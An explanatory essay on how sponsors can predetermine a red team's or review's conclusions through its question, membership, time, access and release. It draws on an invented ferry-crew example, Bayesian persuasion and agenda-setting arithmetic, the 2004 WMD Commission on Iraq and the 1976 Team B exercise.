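# How sponsors can predetermine a red team's conclusions: terms of reference, membership, timetable and release

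## What a captured red team is

A red team is a group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, policies or assumptions. The name comes from American war games of the Cold War, in which a blue team played the United States and a red team played the Soviet Union. Armies, intelligence agencies, companies and AI developers now all commission red teams, and many of these teams read documents, question people and write a report without ever attacking anything. Strategic reviews, commissions and outside assessments also count as red teams if their job is to challenge.

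Mateski (2009), in *Red teaming*, compared nine definitions and found two elements common to most. Red teams look at a problem as an adversary or a contrarian would, and they typically work to the specific need of a client or decision maker. That client is the sponsor, the person or body that commissions the review and normally receives its report. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), the sponsor sets the "exam question", outlines the scope and, if necessary, supplies the authority to do the work. The terms of reference are the written mandate, which states what the review must answer, what it may examine and to whom it reports.

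The people whose plan a red team challenges may also write the rules of the review. A red team is captured when the review's design, or its dependence on the sponsor, rules out conclusions the sponsor does not want or makes them very unlikely, whatever the evidence. Those conclusions are not always critical of the plan. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that an unscrupulous user can turn a red team to "hatchet jobs", where the unwanted conclusion is that the plan is perfectly good.

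### Three types, and why anyone pays for them

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, sorted red teams into three types in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003).

- **Surrogate adversaries** play an enemy or a competitor. The US Army's opposing force at its National Training Center does this with the enemy's presumed tactics and equipment. Other teams of this type try to break into computer systems, and a Navy programme has looked since the early 1970s for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in American missile submarines.
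- **Devil's advocates** criticise the organisation's plans and assumptions, and sometimes offer alternatives. The Board's example is the 1998 committee on the ballistic missile threat under Donald Rumsfeld, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions.
- **Sources of independent judgement**, such as general advisory boards, often draw on people who have held senior posts in industry or government. They serve the sponsor as a sounding board and "kitchen cabinet", meaning an informal circle of advisers.

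These types differ in how easily anyone can check the result. In a talk published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, Micah Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on red teams, described an undercover test in which government testers got fake weapons and explosives through airport screening in 67 of 70 attempts. A sponsor cannot easily dispute that result. A devil's advocate or an advisory board gives a judgement, which nobody can rerun, so it matters far more who made it and under what terms, and capture is harder to spot.

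The Defense Science Board gives mostly defensive reasons for using a red team. A red team is a hedge against surprise, especially catastrophic surprise, and against the social comfort of accepted assumptions. It also hedges against conflicts of interest and against inexperience, which is common in government departments whose leaders stay only a short time. In the book excerpt that accompanies WBUR's *Succeeding By 'Thinking Like The Enemy'* (2015), Zenko puts it as "you cannot grade your own homework". People who built a plan have a stake in it that most outsiders don't have.

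A less respectable reason to commission a red team is that a plan looks stronger for having survived one. The sponsor gets that benefit even if the team never had a real chance to stop the plan. According to a 2017 NDU Press review of Zenko's book, red teams do no good as cover for a decision that the boss has already made.

### How red teams fail

The Defense Science Board thought red teaming important but seldom done very well, and listed the typical causes of failure:

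- The team does not take its assignment seriously. Members of the task force remarked that, in their own service on red teams, they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective.
- The team loses its independence and the bureaucracy "captures" it. The team can also do this to itself, by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants.
- The team sits too far from the people who decide, and becomes marginal.
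- The team has too little contact with "blue", the owners of the plan, who come to regard it as one more critic on the sidelines.
- The team leaks its findings to outsiders and the decision makers stop trusting it.

Surrogate adversaries can also fail by mirroring their own side instead of portraying the adversary's culture, or by not being good enough to give the blue team an interesting fight.

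This list reflects the sponsor's point of view. It counts disclosure to outsiders as a failure, which makes sense for a war plan but less sense for a review meant to reassure the public, because outsiders are its audience.

One of the Board's historical cases contains both kinds of capture. In May 1942 the Japanese navy spent four days gaming its plans for the battle of Midway. Capture from above occurred when the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set aside umpires' rulings that went against the Japanese side. The other kind occurred among the many officers from the operational forces who left dissatisfied, in particular because they thought the plan underestimated the enemy, but did not say so. When someone asked how the carrier force would respond to an American carrier group on its flank, the answer was vague, and nobody had prepared a response when the Japanese met such a group at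 Midway.

### What capture is not

A red team can be wrong without being captured. It can have an open question, the right people, all the files and the freedom to publish, and still misjudge the evidence. The remedy for this kind of honest error is better analysis or a second team.

Shared bias differs from capture in that nobody arranges it. According to the Defense Science Board, Japanese planners for Pearl Harbor all believed that naval war meant battle fleets fighting each other, with aircraft carriers in support, so they never used their war games to examine how carriers would affect the course of the war. An outside red team is a fair remedy for shared bias. The UK Ministry of Defence makes this case about the 2003 Iraq war, where an official inquiry found that intelligence on weapons of mass destruction had carried "misleading and unjustified certainty". But a sponsor who shares the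 bias will tend to choose team members who share it too, and the bias then becomes a cause of capture.

Other red teams find and report serious problems, but little changes. Before September 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a red team that tested airport security undercover. One of its agents, Bogdan Dzakovic, alleged that officials had deliberately covered up its findings. The Transportation Department's inspector general did not substantiate a deliberate cover-up, but found that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence and that its testing generally brought no sustained improvement in screening (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2003).

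On those findings, the FAA ignored its red team but did not capture it, because the team could report the unwelcome result and kept doing so. Dzakovic (2003) maintained his own account two months later, telling the 9/11 Commission in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time, that the FAA had suppressed the warnings, and that in some cases the team had orders not to write up what it found. If he is right about the orders, those tests were cases of capture. The distinction matters because an ignored team needs someone with the power and the will to act on its findings, whereas a captured team needs a different design.

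### The sponsor's four decisions

A sponsor normally decides what the team is asked, who sits on it, how much time and access it gets, and what is released. An invented case shows how each decision can affect the outcome.

Suppose a ferry company wants to cut the crew on its night crossing from twelve to nine, and commissions a red team to examine the plan. Nine people can run the ship on an ordinary night, but they cannot fight a fire and launch the lifeboats at the same time, and the ship has had several small engine fires, all in winter. A team free to reach any conclusion could tell the company to go ahead, go ahead with more training, use the smaller crew only in summer, or keep twelve.

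The question a sponsor sets can rule out some conclusions in advance. If the terms of reference ask how the company should introduce nine-person crews, the team can recommend training or a slow start, but keeping twelve-person crews would not answer the question.

In another case, the company leaves the question open but chooses the members. It appoints three managers from the department that drew up the new roster, and they will return there afterwards. They are free to say "keep twelve", but none of them has ever fought a fire at sea, so they are unlikely to notice that the fire party and the lifeboat party are the same people.

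Suppose instead that the members are experienced sailors, but the company gives them only two weeks in June and no incident log. They see calm crossings and have no evidence that January is different, so they leave out the advice to use nine only in summer.

Finally, even if the team has an open question, good people, a full year and the log, the sponsor can hide its finding by controlling release. The team writes "keep twelve". The company withholds the report and publishes a one-page summary in which it says the team "made recommendations on training". The passengers, the union and the safety regulator never learn what the team told the sponsor.

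Real sponsors rarely do anything so crude at a single point, but mild restrictions add up. If an unwelcome finding has a 70% chance of surviving each of the four decisions, and the chances are independent, it reaches the public about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

A restriction on a red team does not always help to capture it. One long-running American missile-defence programme gave its red teams no classified information. About half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees had to use commercial software and standard machine tools to design, and often build, devices to defeat US defences. The Defense Science Board explains that an earlier task force had worried that the defence was neglecting unsophisticated countermeasures. Testing this required teams that did not know the system, and they could still reach the unwelcome conclusion that simple devices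 might work. Several of the devices were later flight-tested.

### Could it have reported the opposite?

This suggests testing whether the body, as designed, could have reported the opposite conclusion. A reachable conclusion is one that a review could have reported, given its mandate, members, time, access and publication rights. To apply the test, a reader can write down the opposite of the review's main conclusion and check it against the four decisions. The reader would ask whether the mandate allowed that conclusion, whether these members would have found the evidence for it with the files and time they had, and whether they could have told anyone.

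A red team is captured when its sponsor has limited what it can conclude on the main question, even if it is free to criticise other things. If the main question is crew size, a team that may criticise only the training schedule will produce a report full of criticism that looks independent. Capture is a matter of degree, since the choice of members and deadlines usually makes an unwelcome finding unlikely but rarely impossible.

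The CIA's evaluation of its post-September 11 interrogation programme does badly on this test. As Zenko recounts in the excerpt from WBUR, the programme's effectiveness was judged by the staff who developed and managed it and by contractors who had a financial interest in continuing it. The National Security Advisor and the Senate intelligence committee asked for something like a red team, but senior CIA officials never ordered one. The only outside analysis relied on two reviewers. One admitted to lacking the expertise and the other noted that he lacked the information, so neither could make a well-founded case that the programme did not work.

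A welcome conclusion is not enough to show capture, because sound plans also get good reviews. In the ferry example, an outsider might start out 80% confident that a crew of nine is safe. A free team would say "safe" 95% of the time if the crew is safe and 20% of the time if it is not. It would therefore give the company the answer it wants four times out of five, and that answer should raise the outsider's confidence to 95%. A captured team would say "safe" 98% of the time if the crew is safe and 95% of the time if it is not, so its verdict should raise the outsider's confidence only to about 80.5%. The two reports might match word for word, but the captured team was much more likely to say "safe" about an unsafe ship. The design of the review provides the evidence of how likely each team was to do so.

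A red team's verdict alone is weak evidence of whether the team was captured. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts believed were for enriching uranium. According to a book passage reprinted in National Review, the CIA brought together a "red team" of experts from Oak Ridge National Laboratory who had built centrifuges themselves, and they judged the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. Inspectors after the 2003 invasion found no evidence that Iraq had meant them for centrifuges. The team agreed with its sponsor and was apparently wrong, which is as consistent with honest error as with capture. To tell which it was, one would have to know what the CIA asked the experts, which papers it gave them and how long they had.

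### Capture without bad faith

A sponsor can capture a red team without intending to. It may choose insiders because they know the system, set a three-week deadline because the board meets the week after, and keep the report private because it describes weak points that an attacker could use. These reasons are ordinary, but the choices affect what the team can report just as they would if the sponsor had worse motives.

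The members can be just as sincere. Zenko, in the excerpt from WBUR, attributes the problem to daily life in an institution, whose culture captures employees until they adopt their bosses' preferences as their own. In a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, he describes bosses who dislike the analysis they receive but cannot say why, and employees who "attempt to mind-read" them. When a red team lacks a clear objective, as Defense Science Board members remembered from their own service, guessing what the sponsor wants is a natural way for such employees to do the job. The Board also mentions the engineer who has trouble challenging the chief engineer, for whom he has worked and will work again.

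Distancing a red team from the institution only partly solves the problem. In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko said that a team too deep inside an institution becomes captured by its culture, while one too far outside isn't heard. One Marine Corps red teamer compared his team to children at the kids' table, in a separate room in a separate building.

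## How the question can settle the answer

A red team can have the right degree of independence from its sponsor and still be unable to report an obvious finding, because the sponsor wrote the question. Terms of reference are often only a page or two long, and a few words in them can rule out a conclusion before the team has met. The invented ferry company, which wants to cut its night crew from twelve to nine, could do this in at least five ways.

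- It could exclude a subject. A review of "workload and rest" leaves out emergencies, which are the reason nine people are too few.
- It could build in a premise: "Given that modern alarms have removed the need for a large fire party, review the new roster."
- It could choose a convenient standard of comparison, and ask whether nine is as safe as the crews of other ferry lines. The team might truthfully answer yes, even if nine is much less safe than the present twelve.
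- It could limit the admissible evidence to incidents in which someone was hurt. That drops all the small engine fires, because twelve people put them out in time.
- It could ask only how to bring in the smaller crew, and never whether to.

A mandate limited to "how" questions is fairly easy to notice, but a slanted comparison is harder to catch because the reader sees a true sentence ("the roster meets the industry standard") and has to think of the standards the company passed over. Survey designers make similar choices, and the wording of the Canadian government's survey on its AI strategy is one example.

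### A truthful test that favours the sponsor

None of these restrictions requires anyone to lie. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a prosecutor can gain by shaping an investigation when he must report its full result and the judge knows exactly how he shaped it. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. A sponsor makes much the same decisions when it writes terms of reference, so the example applies directly to a review.

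Suppose a company's board must approve or reject a safety policy. It will approve if it thinks the policy is at least 50% likely to be safe, and before any review it puts the chance at 30%. The sponsor also puts the chance at 30%, but it wants approval whether or not the policy is safe, and it picks the test. The board knows which test the sponsor picked and why, and it sees the true result. It then updates its belief by Bayes's rule, weighing how often a safe policy would give that result against how often an unsafe one would.

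With no review the board always rejects, since 30% is below 50%. With a perfect test it approves the 30% of policies that are safe. The sponsor can double that figure by choosing a test that every safe policy passes and that 3 in 7 unsafe policies also pass. For 100 policies, the results are:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unsafe | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

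Half of the 60 policies that pass are safe, so when a policy passes, the board is exactly 50% confident that it is safe and approves it. The board therefore approves 60% of policies, even though it knows that only 30% are safe.

The 3 in 7 comes from the board's threshold. If safe policies always pass and unsafe ones pass at a rate q, a policy that passes is safe with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q). The board will reject the policy unless this probability is at least 0.5, so 0.7q can be at most 0.3, and q at most 3/7. The sponsor wants as many passes as possible, so it sets q at 3/7. It has no reason to let a safe policy fail, because that would lose an approval and make a pass less convincing.

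We can also find the 60% ceiling more quickly. A rational board's beliefs after the test must average to its belief before the test, which is 0.3 here. If the board approves a share A of the time, and is at least 50% confident whenever it does, then 0.5 × A cannot be more than 0.3, so A cannot be more than 0.6. A board that insisted on 90% confidence would limit A to 0.3/0.9, or one third, and the sponsor would gain little over a perfect test.

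The review does not help the board make more correct decisions. If the board had rejected every policy unread, it would have been right about the 70 unsafe ones. With the sponsor's test, it is also right about 70, because it correctly approves 30 and correctly rejects 40.

The table also shows that a failing result is always right, while a passing result is right only half the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that, under the sender's best test, the receiver takes the action the sender likes least only when she is certain it is right. So an occasional damning failure is no evidence that the test was demanding. A ferry review confined to ordinary nights would work this way, passing every safe roster and also every roster that goes wrong only in a fire.

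### Which assumptions carry the result

In this example, the board approves when it is exactly undecided, but the sponsor would lose very little if it didn't. If 2 in 5 unsafe policies pass instead of 3 in 7, the board is about 52% confident that a passing policy is safe, and it approves 58% of the time instead of 60%.

The all-or-nothing decision matters far more. If the board instead scaled a policy's rollout to its confidence, so that 30% confidence meant a 30% rollout, no test could raise the average rollout, because no test can change the board's average belief. The sponsor gains only because the board approves the full rollout whenever its confidence is above the threshold.

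The sponsor also needs to know what the board believes at the start. If it designs its test for a board that starts at 30%, but the board starts at 25%, a pass brings the board to only about 44% and it never approves anything. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption that the prosecutor knows the judge's starting belief. Robertson found that persuasion works less well on a loss-averse judge, who minds convicting an innocent person more than she values a just verdict, but this finding assumes the prosecutor knows exactly how loss-averse she is. A real sponsor would have to make the test stricter to allow for error in its estimates, and would win approval less than 60% of the time.

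Truthful reporting helps the sponsor, because the board knows nobody could have faked a pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sponsor bound to report truthfully gains at least as much as in any other communication game, including those where it can shade or withhold the truth. In one of their examples, tobacco companies commission outside studies on the health effects of smoking. The companies can limit how precise the results will be, but may find it costly to suppress or distort them afterwards. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a sponsor that sometimes dictates the official report, and a reader who cannot tell when.

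Most importantly, the model assumes that the sponsor alone chooses the test and the board cannot get another. A board that could choose its own test would not accept one that 30 out of 70 unsafe policies pass. The model also assumes too much of readers by giving them full knowledge of the test. If a board wrongly believed that only 1 in 10 unsafe policies could pass, a pass would leave it about 81% confident that the policy was safe, when the correct figure was 50%.

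A sponsor can get twice as many approvals as the facts justify even when the reviewers tell the truth and the readers know who is paying. Commissioned reviews are commonly defended on those two grounds, and the proof shows that this defence fails. It establishes only what a sponsor could do, not how often sponsors do it.

### The order of the questions

A mandate often contains several questions, and the order in which a group settles them can change its conclusion. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a test of this at a large flying club to which Plott and Levine belonged. The club was to choose its fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape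 the agenda. They split the decision into a series of votes between groups of options, ordered to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

One success might have been luck, so they ran laboratory experiments on the same kind of voting. They concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". Their model lets people vote in different ways by treating each person as drawing at random from several rules for choosing between groups of options.

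An example with five managers at the ferry company shows how this can work. Two want twelve crew all year, two want nine all year, and one wants nine in summer only. The first four all have "summer only" as their second choice, and the fifth prefers twelve all year to nine all year. In a head-to-head vote, "summer only" beats either of the others by 3 to 2.

If the chair first asks, "Should we cut the crew at all?", three say yes, and "summer only" then beats nine all year. If the chair instead starts with "Should the crew be the same size all year?", four say yes, which removes the "summer only" compromise, and twelve then beats nine by 3 to 2. A chair who wants twelve will start with the second question, and nobody will have obvious grounds to complain.

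The trick depends on managers voting for whichever side contains their favourite. The two who want nine could foresee that the chair's order ends in twelve and vote against same-size crews to save the compromise. According to the theory summarised in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a 1987 paper, an agenda setter is close to a dictator over people who vote sincerely but has much less power over people who vote strategically. The paper adds that the older theory considered only one type of agenda, and that the wider range in real legislatures gives the agenda setter more influence, even over strategic voters. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) still calls it a familiar lesson that strategic agenda-setting can generally steer a group.

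Plott and Levine acknowledged that they did not know the exact principles behind the agenda's power or the limits of the circumstances in which it has this much. They also studied people voting on what they would like to fly, whereas a red team weighs evidence and can reopen an earlier question unless its mandate forbids it. The result applies most directly to commissions whose members disagree and vote on their findings one at a time.

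### The commission on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and had biological and chemical weapons. After the invasion in 2003 the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, found that almost all of this was wrong. The finding raised two questions: how the agencies had got it wrong, and whether officials had made the case for war sound stronger than the agencies' evidence. In February 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, and gave it only the first question.

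In the White House's *Executive Order Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* (2004), Bush directed the commission to assess whether the intelligence agencies as a group had the powers, organisation, training and money to warn of weapons programmes abroad. On Iraq, it had to compare the agencies' pre-war intelligence with what the Iraq Survey Group and others found afterwards. It also had to recommend improvements to the agencies. Its right to "full and complete access" covered only information relevant to that mission.

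Those few paragraphs contain most of the restrictions that the ferry company might have used. They leave out the conduct of officials. They call for comparing the agencies' reports with the facts in Iraq, whereas a test of officials would compare their speeches with the agencies' reports. The President's question also contained a premise. The commission's *Case Study* on Iraq described the question as how the agencies could have been "so mistaken". They had been badly mistaken, so the premise was true, but it placed the error with the agencies before the commission had interviewed anyone.

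In the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the members unanimously called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, and made 74 recommendations. But they said they were "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments". They interviewed many current and former policymakers, but only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgements.

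Under its terms of reference, the commission could examine whether officials had pressed analysts to change their views, but it could not conclude, whatever the evidence, that officials had told the public more than the analysts had told them. The analysts who had worked on Iraq's weapons all said they had not been pressed, and the commission agreed, though it added that their working environment had not encouraged scepticism.

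The WMD Commission had the material to compare officials' public speeches with the intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes, but its mandate stopped it from doing so. By its own account, it had unfettered access to every document the agencies had used in reaching their judgements about those programmes. It also read the articles on them in the President's Daily Brief, the summary that the agencies give the President each morning.

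The restriction also affects the commission's account, in which officials appear largely as people whom the agencies let down. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, for example, was trying to strip doubtful claims out of his speech to the United Nations while the agencies failed to tell him of serious doubts about a key source known as "Curveball". This is a fair criticism of the agencies, but a commission that may judge only the agencies will find fault only with them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*, some critics doubted the conclusions because the mandate ignored how policymakers and intelligence agencies interact. If they were right, the restriction weakened even the commission's diagnosis of the agencies.

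Some readers took the gap to mean that the Bush administration had been cleared. The commission had found no sign that the *Intelligence Community* distorted the evidence, but one day after the report's release, a Washington Times correspondent wrote that the commission had found that the *Bush administration* did not distort it. The advocacy group Media Matters (2005) pointed out the error.

### The same history with a different question

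The Senate Intelligence Committee eventually took up the question that the commission could not. Its first report, in July 2004, had also dealt with the agencies. According to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, Democrats wanted a second phase to test officials' statements against the intelligence, while Republicans wanted to keep to the quality of the intelligence. The outcome was the committee's 2008 report, *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated by Intelligence Information*, which had roughly the terms of reference its title describes.

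Rockefeller (2008), the committee's Democratic chairman, described the method in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, his speech to the Senate on the day of release. The committee compared five major speeches by Bush, Vice President Dick Cheney and Powell, along with other statements by senior officials, with the intelligence available at the time. Rockefeller listed six areas in which the intelligence did not support what officials had said. For example, it did not support the suggestion that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a partnership, and it contradicted statements that Saddam Hussein was prepared to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists.

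The intelligence supported many other statements. Bush's claim in September 2002 that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons was false, but it largely matched what the agencies believed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims* explained. On nuclear weapons, a congressional official told the newspaper that officials' claims had support but "didn't convey the disagreements" among the agencies. The wider question therefore allowed a mixed verdict, but the commission's terms had ruled out any verdict on this point.

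The committee's review was also limited. It checked statements against the intelligence, not the truth, so a false statement could count as substantiated. Rockefeller said the committee did not judge why a statement lacked support. It therefore could not conclude either "they lied" or "they made an honest mistake". It also left out statements by members of Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney* describes dissenting views in which Republicans quoted Rockefeller, Hillary Clinton and others who had often echoed the administration's language about Iraq. Christopher Bond, the committee's senior Republican, and three colleagues called the report a waste of time and resources, and Bond accused the Democrats of having "cherry-picked information". The committee adopted the report by 10 votes to 5.

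### When a limit becomes a fix

A defender of the commission could fairly say that every review needs limits. The commission had less than fourteen months, and Bush's order also covered Libya, Afghanistan and weapons threats in general. One can also argue that Congress should judge a President's speeches, rather than a commission he appointed to advise him.

This defence works well for another of the commission's exclusions. Bush did not ask the commission to determine whether Iraq had possessed the weapons, because the Iraq Survey Group already had that job. The exclusion protected nobody, because the survey group was free to give an answer that embarrassed the President and did so.

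Excluding policymakers from the inquiry protected the sponsor by removing the finding that would have hurt him, and no other body was certain to take up the question. According to The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, Pat Roberts, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, was backing away in 2005 from his promise to investigate how the administration had used the intelligence, and was calling such an inquiry pointless. Rockefeller also said that Roberts's committee had abruptly ended its investigation of a Pentagon policy office in 2004. The public got its answer about officials' statements three years after the commission reported, once Democrats controlled the Senate.

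Whether terms merely limit a red team or fix its answer therefore depends mostly on which conclusions they rule out, and on whether anyone else is able and obliged to reach them. One test is whether a sponsor who hoped for the opposite answer would accept the same terms. Someone who suspected officials of exaggerating could have accepted leaving the search for weapons to the Iraq Survey Group, but would not have agreed to leave out the officials. The terms for the missile-defence teams that worked without classified information pass this test easily, because a sceptic of the defences would also have wanted to know what amateurs could do to them.

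By that standard the commission reviewed the agencies freely and severely, but as an inquiry into why the United States told the world that Iraq had these weapons, it was captured, however honest its members were. They deserve credit for saying plainly what they had not been allowed to examine, although the Washington Times missed that statement.

The Senate committee does better on the test, but not perfectly. Rockefeller defended leaving out Congress on the grounds that its members did not speak with the President's authority, did not see the daily briefs, and received the October 2002 estimate only three days before the Senate was due to vote. Those differences are real, and the committee could still find for or against the officials. But the exclusion spared members of Congress, including the chairman, a comparison that their opponents were eager to make.

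## Who is chosen: the Team B exercise of 1976

A sponsor can leave the question open and still get the answer it wants by choosing people who already believe it. Team B, a group of outsiders who in 1976 challenged the American intelligence agencies' view of Soviet nuclear strength, is a well-documented example. The main official account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee examined how officials had set up and run the exercise, but did not try to judge whether Team B was right about the Soviet Union.

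Each year the intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of the Soviet forces that could attack the United States. According to Senator Gary Hart, a member of the committee, the estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars of defence spending. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, scientists, retired officers and public figures who reviewed the agencies' work, thought the estimates were too low. In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Gerald Ford. William Colby, then director of the CIA, replied with the unanimous backing of the agencies' chiefs that the board should first examine an estimate already being prepared. The board found weaknesses in it and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, consented, and by June he and the board had agreed on the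 ground rules.

The board had reason to be suspicious. Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official, recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of a CIA history, that the agencies predicted in 1964 that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, when it actually had 1,371. The CIA itself conceded in a February 1976 review that the estimates of the mid and late 1960s had not conveyed how determined the Soviets were to build up their forces.

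Because this board wanted criticism, the unwelcome conclusion was that the estimates were about right, or even too high.

### Three panels

The exercise had three panels of outsiders, all with access to the data used by the agencies' own analysts ("Team A"). According to the Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, one panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another the effect of Soviet air defences on American bombers, and the third what the Soviet Union intended to do with its forces. "Team B" usually refers to this third panel, the objectives panel.

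The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the two technical panels had a "mutual give-and-take" with the agencies and made a constructive contribution. The objectives panel made some useful technical criticisms, but neither side conceded much on the broader issues. The committee wrote that this was because the panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and that its composition meant the outcome was "predetermined".

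The panel had ten members. Its chairman, Richard Pipes, was a Harvard historian of Russia and a critic of détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union. Paul Nitze was a former deputy secretary of defence. Daniel Graham was a general who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had long taken a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA. The others included two more generals, a former ambassador to Moscow and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control specialist.

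Accounts differ on who picked Team B's members. The committee found that members of the advisory board took "an active role" in the selection. Pipes (1986) denied this in *Team B*. He wrote that he had never met a member of the board before he joined the team, that Bush chose him after the CIA had failed to get two other people, and that he then chose the rest. The CIA gave him a list, mostly of military officers and defence scientists, and he took two names from it. He proposed nine more, and the CIA rejected two of them.

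His version hardly weakens the committee's point. Bush appointed a chairman whose opinion of détente was on record, and the chairman chose most of his colleagues. A sponsor can therefore shape a ten-member team by selecting only its chairman.

The panels differed in subject as well as in membership, which weakens the comparison between them. Paul Warnke, an arms control official whom the Militarist Monitor quotes, thought that outsiders might usefully assess Soviet capabilities, but that "independent" analysis of Soviet objectives was obviously impractical. He may be partly right, since analysts can learn a good deal about a missile's accuracy from test flights but cannot see intentions in satellite photographs.

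The intelligence agencies, a more mixed group than Team B, considered Soviet objectives in the same months. In the official estimate of December 1976, Garthoff recounts, they split three ways on whether the Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. The main text held that the Soviet leaders were striving for forces that would leave them better off than the United States, but did not judge whether they thought this realistic. The State Department dissented, arguing that they did not regard winning as a practical aim. The military intelligence services dissented in the other direction. Team B had access to the same data but signed a single assessment, although Pipes describes heated exchanges and talk of a minority statement. Since the data allowed more than one reading, the panel's agreement probably owed a lot to who was on it.

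### The arithmetic of picking a panel

Suppose 30% of the qualified experts on a subject hold some view, and someone draws a panel of nine at random from a large field. The chance that exactly k of the nine hold the view is C(9,k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(9−k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of nine. A majority is at least five. The chances for five, six and seven are 7.4%, 2.1% and 0.4%, and those for eight and nine are tiny, so people who hold the view form a majority about 10% of the time.

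A sponsor can make that majority certain by picking only some of the members. The table shows what happens if the sponsor gives some seats to people who hold the view and fills the rest by lot.

| Seats the sponsor fills | Chance of a majority for the view |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 100% |

A sponsor who appoints three friendly members to a team of nine makes the sponsor's answer more likely than not, and a reader who checked the list would still see six people chosen fairly.

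The members' qualifications would not expose the sponsor either. If 30 of the 100 experts in a field hold the minority view, the sponsor can fill a panel of nine with the most distinguished of them. Readers learn more from what the members said about the subject before their appointment. The members of a randomly drawn panel would all hold the minority view only about once in 50,000 draws, so if they all held it beforehand, somebody almost certainly chose them for it.

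Team B's conclusions could have been predetermined without any dishonesty, since all ten members could have argued exactly what they believed. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended the team, asked whether "predetermined" meant that they had written academically dishonest analyses. Reviewers may also hope for more paid work from a sponsor, but that motive explains little here because the panel was due to dissolve within months.

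### A bad afternoon at the CIA

On 5 November 1976 the objectives panel met the agencies' analysts at CIA headquarters so that the two sides could criticise each other's drafts. Howard Stoertz, the head of Team A, sat at the back and let his junior staff speak first. According to Pipes, some of them were barely out of graduate school, and they faced generals, senior officials and professors. When a member of Team B asked Team A's first speaker a question, the speaker sat with his mouth open and could not answer.

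The committee rightly blamed the agencies for this mismatch, since no sponsor forced them to send junior analysts. But it shows that the choice of people matters on both sides of a review. The outcome of such a confrontation partly reflects rank and fluency, and the young analysts might have done better in writing.

Pipes thought that Team B had also changed the estimate itself. He wrote that the version Team A presented to the board on 2 December agreed with Team B on all essential points, and he suspected that Bush had ordered the changes. Stoertz disputed this in a letter to the magazine that had published Pipes's article. He wrote that the agencies had grown more concerned each year because of mounting evidence about Soviet weapons. They had accepted some valid points from the three panels, he said, but had not simply adopted the panels' views, some of which were "quite extreme". The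 Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also rejected a press report that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees", and Garthoff thinks that Team B's main direct effect was to make some of the CIA's wording more cautious. In 1986 Pipes replied that a comparison of the drafts would prove him right, but the drafts were still secret.

### Drift and leaks

Bush and the board had agreed that the outsiders would write alternatives to certain parts of the 1976 estimate, but the objectives panel spent much of its effort criticising much older estimates. Pipes said he had asked CIA officials how far he could go, and their reply was so vague that he thought the decision was his. When the CIA asked the team not to engage in "recriminations" about its record, the team decided to ignore the request. Pipes compared his panel to the commission on the *Challenger* space shuttle, which looked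 beyond the failed booster to NASA's management. He argued that if the agencies' methods were at fault, correcting one estimate would do little good after the panel disbanded.

This is a fair argument for a wider inquiry, and the team showed real independence from the CIA, which it was reviewing, by ignoring the agency's request. But it was less independent of the board that wanted the criticism. Robert Galvin, the board member assigned to deal with the team, had agreed with Pipes's reasoning in early September. The wider scope also suited the panel's case, because it was the 1960s estimates that had been far too low. The committee added that monitoring of the panel's procedures had been "fairly loose".

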